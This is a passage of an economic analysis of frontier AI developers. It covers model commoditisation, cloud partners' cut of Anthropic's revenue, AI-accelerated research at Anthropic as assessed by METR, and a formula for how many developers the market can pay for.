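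Goldstein and Salib's argument allows for some premium, because the best model can do things that followers' models cannot yet. It does not explain why the premium should last if followers keep catching up. One reason is that the most valuable work keeps changing. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

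Nicolas concludes that a developer does not need a lasting advantage from any one model as long as it keeps producing the next one first. By the time a model becomes a commodity, the developer is selling a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI release leading models at a median interval of eight weeks, about half the time open models need to catch up.

This answers the claim that developers cannot make a profit, but they must recover each model's development cost before competitors catch up. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and stays ahead for four months, it has to bring in $250 million a month more than it costs to run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, although much of that pays for serving customers. If development costs grow at a similar rate, the extra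 revenue has to grow with them. Few companies could keep that up, so older models could become cheap while only two or three developers remain at the frontier, as Sutton's theory would suggest.

### What the view predicts

The price of a given level of capability should keep falling several-fold a year, even after investors stop covering losses. Once a competitor matches the leader's model, the leader should have to cut that model's price to near the cost of running it. A leader that could keep the old price would have some advantage other than capability, such as customers who find it hard to leave.

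In the strong version of the view, profit margins should be thin. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion of revenue but keep only 1%, or $100 billion, as profit. They offer this as one plausible outcome among many. The scenario fits poorly with their point that customers want different things from a model, since companies whose products differ can usually charge more than cost. It is also far from present conditions. Nicolas cites readings of Anthropic's prospectus that put its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, between 65% and 85%.

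In Nicolas's version of this view, a developer can earn high margins, but only while it stays ahead. If its next model is late, its premium should disappear within about four months.

If this view is right, new developers should also keep getting close to the frontier for much less than the leader spends, even as the leader's costs rise. The view would be less plausible if followers fell further behind, or if most of them stopped training general-purpose models because they could no longer afford to.

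## The view that owners of chips, clouds and distribution will share the market

Even if models become interchangeable, developers will still need computers to run them and a way to reach customers. Some economists therefore expect the companies that own the computers and distribution channels to earn much of the money. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could then do well whichever model is best.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) use the economics of innovation to argue for this view in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expect a few large technology companies to control the most capable models while newcomers mostly build applications on those models, much as small companies write apps for phones.

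### Who profits from an invention that others can copy

Azoulay and colleagues start from a 1986 article by the economist David Teece about who profits from an innovation. He argues that this depends on appropriability and complementary assets. Appropriability is how well an innovator can keep others from copying the invention, whether through patents, secrecy or skills that are hard to write down. Complementary assets are the other things a company needs to make money from it, such as factories, a sales force, regulatory approval or a trusted brand.

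*Going Headless?* (2026) gives the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner. Other manufacturers developed their own scanners, and some, such as General Electric, already had the sales and service staff that hospitals relied on. EMI left the business within about a decade.

An asset brings its owner extra profit only if it is scarce. Suppose customers will pay $10 for a task that costs a cloud company $4 in computing. If five developers have equally good models but only one cloud can reach the customers, the developers bid against each other for access and the cloud keeps most of the remaining $6. If one developer has a much better model and five clouds can run it, the clouds undercut each other until they charge little more than $4. The developer then keeps most of the $6, though it still has to pay for research and training.

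*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) explains that complementary assets matter most when copying is easy. They can also shield a company from competitors long after its invention has lost protection. Azoulay and colleagues point out that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin, more than two decades after the patents on its formulation expired.

### How the argument applies to frontier models

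Azoulay and colleagues find that patents protect models poorly. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and much AI research may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better because a developer can hide its model's parameters and training data, and because researchers learn much of the necessary skill through trial and error.

But researchers change jobs and secrets leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began accepting requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the model's parameters on an internet forum. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that secrecy is unlikely to keep newcomers out for long. This is consistent with 2026 data, in which open models lagged by an average of only four months.

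The leak did not stop customers from adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however. Azoulay and colleagues expect established companies to benefit from six complementary assets:

- computing for training
- the capacity to serve many users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring models
- private training data
- feedback from users

A company that controls distribution, such as the owner of a web browser or messaging app, can make its own model the default and use a person's location or browsing history to improve the answers. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that strict safety requirements could help established companies, much as Europe's privacy law increased concentration among suppliers of web services.

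Some of these assets look less important than they did in 2024. User feedback, for example, gives a weaker advantage when developers can improve models in practice environments. Computing is harder to judge because its availability depends on how much a company needs. *Going Headless?* calls it a generic asset for companies that build AI for a particular industry, because anyone can rent it. That is true for a company that needs a few hundred chips, but few suppliers can provide the gigawatts of capacity that a frontier developer needs.

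Companies that run open models for customers cannot charge much, because anyone can rent suitable computers and run the same models. Mozilla, which supports open models, estimates that they account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the revenue, according to Tech Policy Press.

The owner of an asset may also sell competitors access to it. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that lasting market power in AI depends largely on whether companies can trade data with each other. A developer without its own data can buy what it needs if owners will sell, but owners who refuse keep an advantage that rivals cannot easily match. Vipra and Korinek expect developers to seek mergers or close ties with large technology companies partly to get such data. They add that other industries also have valuable data. A shoe manufacturer, for example, would get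 the most from a model adapted to its own records, and a developer would find it hard to replace the manufacturer.

If cloud companies sell computing capacity to every developer, owning that capacity brings them income but does not keep rival developers out of the market.

### Anthropic's dependence on its cloud partners

Anthropic is the best test of this view because its prospectus discloses many of its dealings with cloud companies. The revenue figures below come from Rijo, and the shares from 龙 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

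| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Share sold through cloud companies | 11% | 32% | 47% | 48% |

Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected for Anthropic in 2025, but their cut may have risen since. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, reports that Anthropic's fees to companies that sell its models were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Haranas says that this spending excludes cloud companies. It does exclude Anthropic's payments for computing, but the Reuters reporting that 龙 summarizes puts the clouds' cut of sales in the same category of expenses. That cut was $351 million in 2025, when all such fees rose by $341 million, so nearly all of the fees apparently went to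 cloud companies.

If that was still true in 2026, cloud companies kept about 35 cents of each dollar. At that rate, their cut of Anthropic's third-quarter sales would be about $2.8 billion, compared with $1.3 billion at the 2025 rate. But consulting firms and other resellers may have received part of the increase, so 35 cents is probably an upper estimate.

Anthropic also spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. Together with the $2.7 billion in fees, this meant that about 72 cents of every dollar of revenue went to suppliers and sales partners. Computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Suppliers have to spend much of this money on chips, buildings and electricity rather than keeping it as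 profit.

The cloud companies also benefit as shareholders. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. In the first quarter, it recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake, according to Fortune, more than three times Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. Most of these gains were on paper, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse some of them.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how investments in Anthropic depend on its commercial agreements. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts. Amazon offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and acts as a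 lender by agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

These ties give the cloud companies influence over a competitor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they can see its prices and contract terms, which might affect how much computing capacity they give it or how hard they promote its models. Anthropic would also find it hard to leave these suppliers. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

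But the cloud companies do not control Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Google or Amazon therefore could not take over Anthropic by buying its shares on the stock market.

Anthropic also gains from having several partners. It describes the cloud companies' sales forces as an advantage, because these sales forces already serve the businesses it wants to reach. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, Amazon's customers could buy the model from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, which would weaken Amazon's position in negotiations with Anthropic.

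### OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta

OpenAI has also spread its purchases across suppliers. In a restructuring in October 2025, it committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. But AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts about $300 billion of OpenAI contracts with Oracle, so Microsoft is no longer its largest supplier by contract value. The cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how easily it could leave either company. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and buys its models as well as reselling them.

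SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic even though its own Grok models compete with Claude. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. By October they had expanded the deal. Zinner reports that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

Few customers buy Grok, so SpaceX may earn more by renting its computers to Anthropic, a stronger developer, than by using them for its own models. This fits the view that owners of computing can profit from a rival's success. But the rental is less secure for Anthropic than its cloud contracts. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the computers back if Grok became more popular.

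Meta has computing power and distribution but has not turned them into a leading model. In early 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. Azoulay and colleagues put the chips' retail value at about $10 billion. They hoped Meta might act as a "rogue" giant, releasing open models to attract researchers and improve its other products. This would give smaller companies an alternative to Google and OpenAI. But by late 2026 Meta's Llama models had little effect on the market, and Chinese developers were releasing many of the strongest open models. Some of these developers, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, are not technology giants.

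### How well the view explains the market so far

Google is the hardest case for this view. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had its own chips, a cloud, a web browser and billions of users, and its researchers had invented the transformer. OpenAI still captured most of the early spending on generative AI, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, later overtook OpenAI in revenue. Google, Meta and Amazon all had more complementary assets than either start-up, so owning these assets isn't enough to make a company's own model the leader. Access to them still mattered, because both start-ups had to rely on larger companies for computing.

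Distribution may take longer to have an effect. Parameter reports figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that ChatGPT's share of visits to leading AI sites fell from 66% in July 2025 to 50% in March 2026, when Gemini had 22% and Claude 10%. Google's ability to put Gemini in front of its existing users could have contributed to that decline, but so could better models. Visits are also a poor measure of sales to businesses, where Anthropic is strongest.

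Azoulay and colleagues allowed for a result like this. They thought the market would still become concentrated, but that the decisive assets might not exist yet and new companies might own them. Anthropic is trying to build such assets. By the end of September 2026, more than 150,000 people at over 4,000 organizations had joined its partner network and earned certificates in using Claude, according to Haranas. Consultants who have trained on one developer's models may be more likely to recommend them to clients.

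Vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the industry, has also increased competition in chips. Slawson warns in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that companies with power over chips, clouds or operating systems could use it to dominate AI. They might deny rivals the supplies they need (input foreclosure) or cut off rivals' routes to buyers (customer foreclosure). 星島日報 reports that regulators have taken an interest in Anthropic's ties to cloud companies.

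Google now offers its own AI chips, called TPUs, to competing developers as an alternative to Nvidia's. Anthropic has committed to buy TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a separate arrangement in which investors would borrow about $36 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with Trainium chips, which Amazon designs.

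A developer that can choose among Nvidia, Google and Amazon has more bargaining power than one that depends on Nvidia alone. Google profits whether customers choose its own models or Anthropic's, because it sells computing to Anthropic. Google could stop offering capacity to rivals when existing contracts end, but it would lose the income, and Amazon or Nvidia's other customers could supply them instead.

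So far, owning chips, clouds or distribution has helped companies earn money from other developers more reliably than it has made their own models popular. The bolder prediction that large technology companies will displace independent developers would gain support if OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers to Google while their models remained as good as Gemini. A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would also support it if the developer still had a competitive model. If the developer had already fallen behind technically, the rising cost of research would better explain the deal.

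A rising cloud commission would be an earlier sign. If Amazon and Google really have raised their cut from 16 cents to about 35, they have gained bargaining power even as Anthropic has grown quickly. If Anthropic instead sells more directly or persuades the clouds to accept a smaller cut, its models are probably scarcer than the clouds' services.

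## The view that AI-run research will let a leader pull away

A developer has more bargaining power over cloud companies when its models are hard to replace, and it could keep them that way by improving them faster than its competitors improve theirs. Some people expect a developer to manage this because models increasingly do the research that produces the next models. A developer with a slightly better model would then do better research, and its lead would grow.

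Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop". The lead grows only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help (recursive self-improvement), and its developer ends up with a large monopoly.

Anthropic has told investors that it is pursuing AI-run research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the core business plan in the October prospectus as "closing the loop", and reports a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. A developer that believes AI-run research will let a leader pull away has a reason to pay for research that its next model alone would not earn back, because falling behind once could also make every later model worse than its rivals'.

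### A lag in time and a gap in capability

A follower's lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The gap is how much more capable the leader's model is on a given day. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader's model is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower's.

A four-month lag leaves the leader's model 1.26 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every year, and 2.2 times as capable if it doubles every 3.6 months. The follower still matches each of the leader's models four months later, but customers choose between the models on sale today, and faster doubling widens the gap between those.

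A feedback loop can also change the lag. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and both developers have been doubling their models' capability every year. The leader's models then become good enough at research to double its pace of progress. The lag a year later depends on when the follower's pace doubles too.

| When the follower's pace doubles | Follower's lag after a year | Leader's advantage after a year |
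|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 2 months | 1.26 times |
| When its own models reach the level at which the leader sped up | 4 months | 1.59 times |
| Never | 8 months | 2.52 times |

The first case could arise if the leader sells its best model and the follower's researchers use it. In the second case, each developer relies on its own models, so the follower repeats the leader's path four months later, and the gap widens even though the lag stays the same. The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to complete some stage, perhaps because it has too few chips to run thousands of research agents.

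A leader could also lengthen the lag by keeping its best model for its own researchers, but it would lose sales. Using each model internally for a few months before selling it would cost less.

Such delays also make the lag hard to see from outside. Suppose a follower releases an equally good model four months after the leader. If the leader had already used its model internally for three months and the follower had used its own for one, the follower's researchers were six months behind.

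### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of the pace of progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people ten hours in much less time.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

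p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days in the measurements that Tadepalli cites. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

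The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This helps in estimating the gap between developers, which depends only on the doubling time and the lag. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, give or take 10%, a leader four months ahead would have a time horizon 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as its follower's. However, METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

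A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this difference does not explain the rapid growth since then.

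A larger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a program can check, and much research does not. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models remain weak at choosing what to investigate, people will still have to do it, and better models will speed up research less than their time horizons suggest.

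### How much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes their findings. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the multiple were around 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

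The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the feedback loop or a larger speedup at Anthropic than at its rivals would produce this pattern. But METR says the cause may instead be that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' are.

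Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump and otherwise kept to its old pace.

Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's public account was also less striking than its private one. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, though Anthropic thought its own central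 estimate was more likely too high than too low.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capability improves through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the old pace and only algorithmic progress sped up, that part would have to triple for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

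Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally,

R = √(L × E)

where R is the rate of algorithmic progress, L is research labor and E is the computing available for experiments. If E does not change, doubling R takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

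Under the same formula, slightly better models give a leader only a limited advantage. Suppose two developers have equal computing power, but the leader's models make its researchers twice as productive as its rival's. The leader's algorithms would improve 1.41 times as fast as the rival's and its models about 1.2 times as fast overall, so it would gain about two and a half months over a year. A leader that also had more computing power would gain faster.

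### Other evidence on research speed

Cotra's estimate is much higher than what most people report about their own work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, by the median answer, and three times as fast. They expected the tools to make it 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Such answers are hard to rely on. METR (2026) criticized the small sample and question wording of a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence about automated research in a February report.

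A controlled experiment would be better, but has become hard to run. METR (2026) started one in August 2025 to compare programmers' speed with and without AI. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, which would make the experiment understate AI's effect on speed.

Counting code doesn't settle the question either. In July, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output meant for research. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with the extra code worth little because other work held researchers back. Or coding may have sped up much less, with the extra code worth more.

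OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments.

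*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models).

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside AI companies undermines forecasts based on METR's chart. Extending the chart gives the best model in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, but Naam's comparison implies about 12 minutes on real work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies.

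These figures are consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher days if its mistakes are easy to spot. But the figures are evidence against assuming that a model with a 24-hour horizon can replace a researcher for three working days.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson concluded from the METR study that full automation was closer, but only moderately raised the estimated chance of continued acceleration. The main doubt is whether limited computing power for experiments will hold researchers back.

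On a strong version of that view, extra research labor achieves little unless computing also grows faster. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules this out, because labor sped up while the growth of computing did not. Computing could still become the limit later. Some new methods may work only in larger training runs, so even very fast researchers might have to wait for bigger computers. METR saw no such limit ahead, but Anthropic removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report.

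A leader can pull away even if progress does not keep accelerating. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop. In the earlier example, the leader doubled its pace once, the follower did not speed up, and the follower's lag doubled within a year.

Leaks of ideas make it harder for a leader to pull away. If every important idea reached rivals within six months, a follower with enough computing power could stay about six months behind, however fast the leader moved. The gap in capability might still be large, because a leader working at twice the old pace would make what used to be a year's progress in those six months. Automated research could also make leaks more valuable to rivals, since each month's results would contain more progress. Anthropic's decision to withhold so much of METR's evidence suggests that it takes the risk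 of leaks seriously.

Forecasts of automated AI research range from months to decades. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

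On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, well before METR studied Anthropic, the researcher Ege Erdil argued for timelines of decades and doubted that automated research would set off a runaway acceleration. If Erdil is right, the number of developers at the end of 2029 will probably depend more on costs and customers than on automated research.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be the dates when several developers first used models of a given capability internally. If Anthropic's rivals speed up when their own models reach the level Anthropic's had in October 2025, the gap in capability will widen, but the lag in time should hold steady. If they speed up sooner, they are probably benefiting from tools or ideas developed elsewhere. If they reach that level and don't speed up, the lag will grow, and the case for a single dominant developer will be much stronger.

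Developers could also test how much computing power limits their research by giving similar teams different amounts of it. If teams with fewer chips produced nearly as many useful ideas, better models would be worth more to a leader than Cotra's formula implies. Naam wants every developer to publish internal data, as OpenAI has done. But a developer that believes in the feedback loop has a strong reason to keep such results secret, because they could help its rivals catch up.

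## How many developers the market can pay for

A developer has to cover its research and training costs from what customers pay, unless investors or a parent company make up the difference. Suppose customers spend R a year on frontier models, and developers keep a share m of that after paying to serve the requests. Each developer must also spend F a year on development to stay at the frontier. If N developers split the market equally, each has mR/N left for development and breaks even only if that is at least F. The largest number that can break even is therefore

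N = mR/F

If R is $100 billion, m is 0.7 and F is $20 billion, the developers have $70 billion between them for development, and N is 3.5. The market can pay for three developers. With a fourth, all of them would have less than the $20 billion they each need.

These inputs are illustrative but close to the figures for mid-2026. Growth rates affect N more than the starting values do. If revenue triples every year while F quadruples, N falls by a quarter each year and is about 1.5 after three years. If revenue grows 3.5-fold every year while F triples, N rises to about 5.6 over the same period. The table keeps m at 0.7.

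| Yearly growth in revenue | N after three years if F triples each year | N after three years if F quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.5-fold | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 4-fold | 8.3 | 3.5 |

Small errors in the growth rates can therefore change the answer substantially. If a forecaster expects revenue to grow threefold and costs fourfold, but revenue grows 3.3-fold and costs 3.6-fold, each forecast is off by only 10%, yet N would be 2.7 instead of 1.5. An N below 1 means that even one developer could not pay for that much development, so spending would have to slow down.

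The formula leaves out several things, including differences in size between developers. In the example, each developer needs about $29 billion of revenue to break even, so if the leader takes half of the $100 billion, the remaining $50 billion supports only one more.

Timing also matters because customers pay for a model after its developer has built it. If revenue triples every year and arrives six months after the spending, the money available is 1.7 times as large and N is about 6. A fast-growing developer can therefore be closer to breaking even than it appears from its accounts, but only while it keeps growing.

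Technology does not fix F either. Developers may spend more because the market has grown, as Sutton's theory predicts, and this extra spending would stop N from rising.

### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public source for these quantities, but press accounts of it conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Kahn also reports that Anthropic earned more than two dollars for every dollar spent on computing. But those costs total $12.1 billion, and revenue of $16.3 billion is only 1.35 times that.

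The filing resolves most of the conflict. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total for all computing in the half-year that is less than Kahn's $9.7 billion for research alone. Kahn's figure is probably Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including salaries. The ratio was two to one only in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). For the half-year it was 1.82 to one.

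The quarterly figures below come from Parekh, Tully and Sacra, with computing for early 2026 worked out by subtraction.

| | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $0.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $0.40 | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

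Anthropic's serving costs of $2.4 billion leave 85% of its first-half revenue, the same margin Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That calculation leaves out the fees Anthropic pays to companies that sell its models. Those fees were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, so subtracting them too leaves at most 69%, close to the 0.7 in the example.

Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used data on computing to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. The gap between 44% and 85% depends mostly on how much computing is counted as serving customers. The company can use the same chips to answer requests in the afternoon and train a model at night, so outsiders have to rely on how it divides the cost.

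The calculation also needs the cost of development. Research and development spending of $9.7 billion in six months is about $19 billion a year, again close to the example. Spending then rose quickly. If serving customers still took about 15% of revenue in the third quarter, roughly $7.3 billion of that quarter's computing costs went to other uses, mainly research. That is $29 billion a year before salaries. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning revenue at a rate of $108 billion a year, so with a margin of 69%, N was about 2.5. Including salaries would lower N, and including Google's unknown revenue from Gemini would raise it.

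These numbers substantially change Goldstein and Salib's case for a competitive market. They cited speculation that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. If that were a developer's only spending in a year, a $100 billion market with the same margin could support 70 developers. Anthropic spent nearly ten times as much on research and development in half a year. The $1 billion figure may still be realistic for a follower that trains one good model a year and copies what others have discovered. Such a company might keep only 30 cents of each dollar after serving costs, because its customers can get similar models elsewhere, but it would break even on $3.3 billion of revenue. The market could then have two or three developers at the frontier and many behind it.

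The largest headline losses have little bearing on how many developers the market can pay for. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but Sacra attributes $94 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss was $1.3 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash.

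### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported 2025 results as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. OpenAI's loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, when its revenue was $10 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) notes that the loss per dollar of revenue still fell, from $1.50 to $1.09.

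These adjusted figures leave out $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Pejic writes that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, which is about right if that pay is included. The multiple is not very informative by itself, because Anthropic's $567 million loss included $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Anthropic's own adjusted figures, which exclude those charges and share-based pay, show a profit of about $2.5 billion.

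OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion in the quarter and Anthropic's were about $14.4 billion, although Anthropic had 70% more revenue. Part of OpenAI's cost comes from serving free ChatGPT users. If OpenAI kept 70 cents of each additional dollar of revenue and held its other costs constant, it would need about $25.6 billion of revenue a quarter to break even, two and a half times what it had. But a developer can hardly hold its research spending constant if it expects its rivals to keep raising theirs.

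### Whether revenue will outgrow development costs

Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those estimates include spending on computing for customers, so they are only a rough guide to F.

Revenue has grown at a similar rate or faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' run-rate revenue together, so that customers moving from one to the other do not count as growth. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

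Whether a company's revenue is growing faster than its costs can depend on the period measured. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 12 times its level a year earlier, while its spending on computing was 4.8 times as high, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Between the second and third quarters, however, its revenue rose 47% and its computing spending 78%. A year of growth at those quarterly rates would multiply revenue by more than 4.5 and computing spending by about ten. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its costs between the same two quarters, with revenue rising by about half and adjusted costs by about a quarter.

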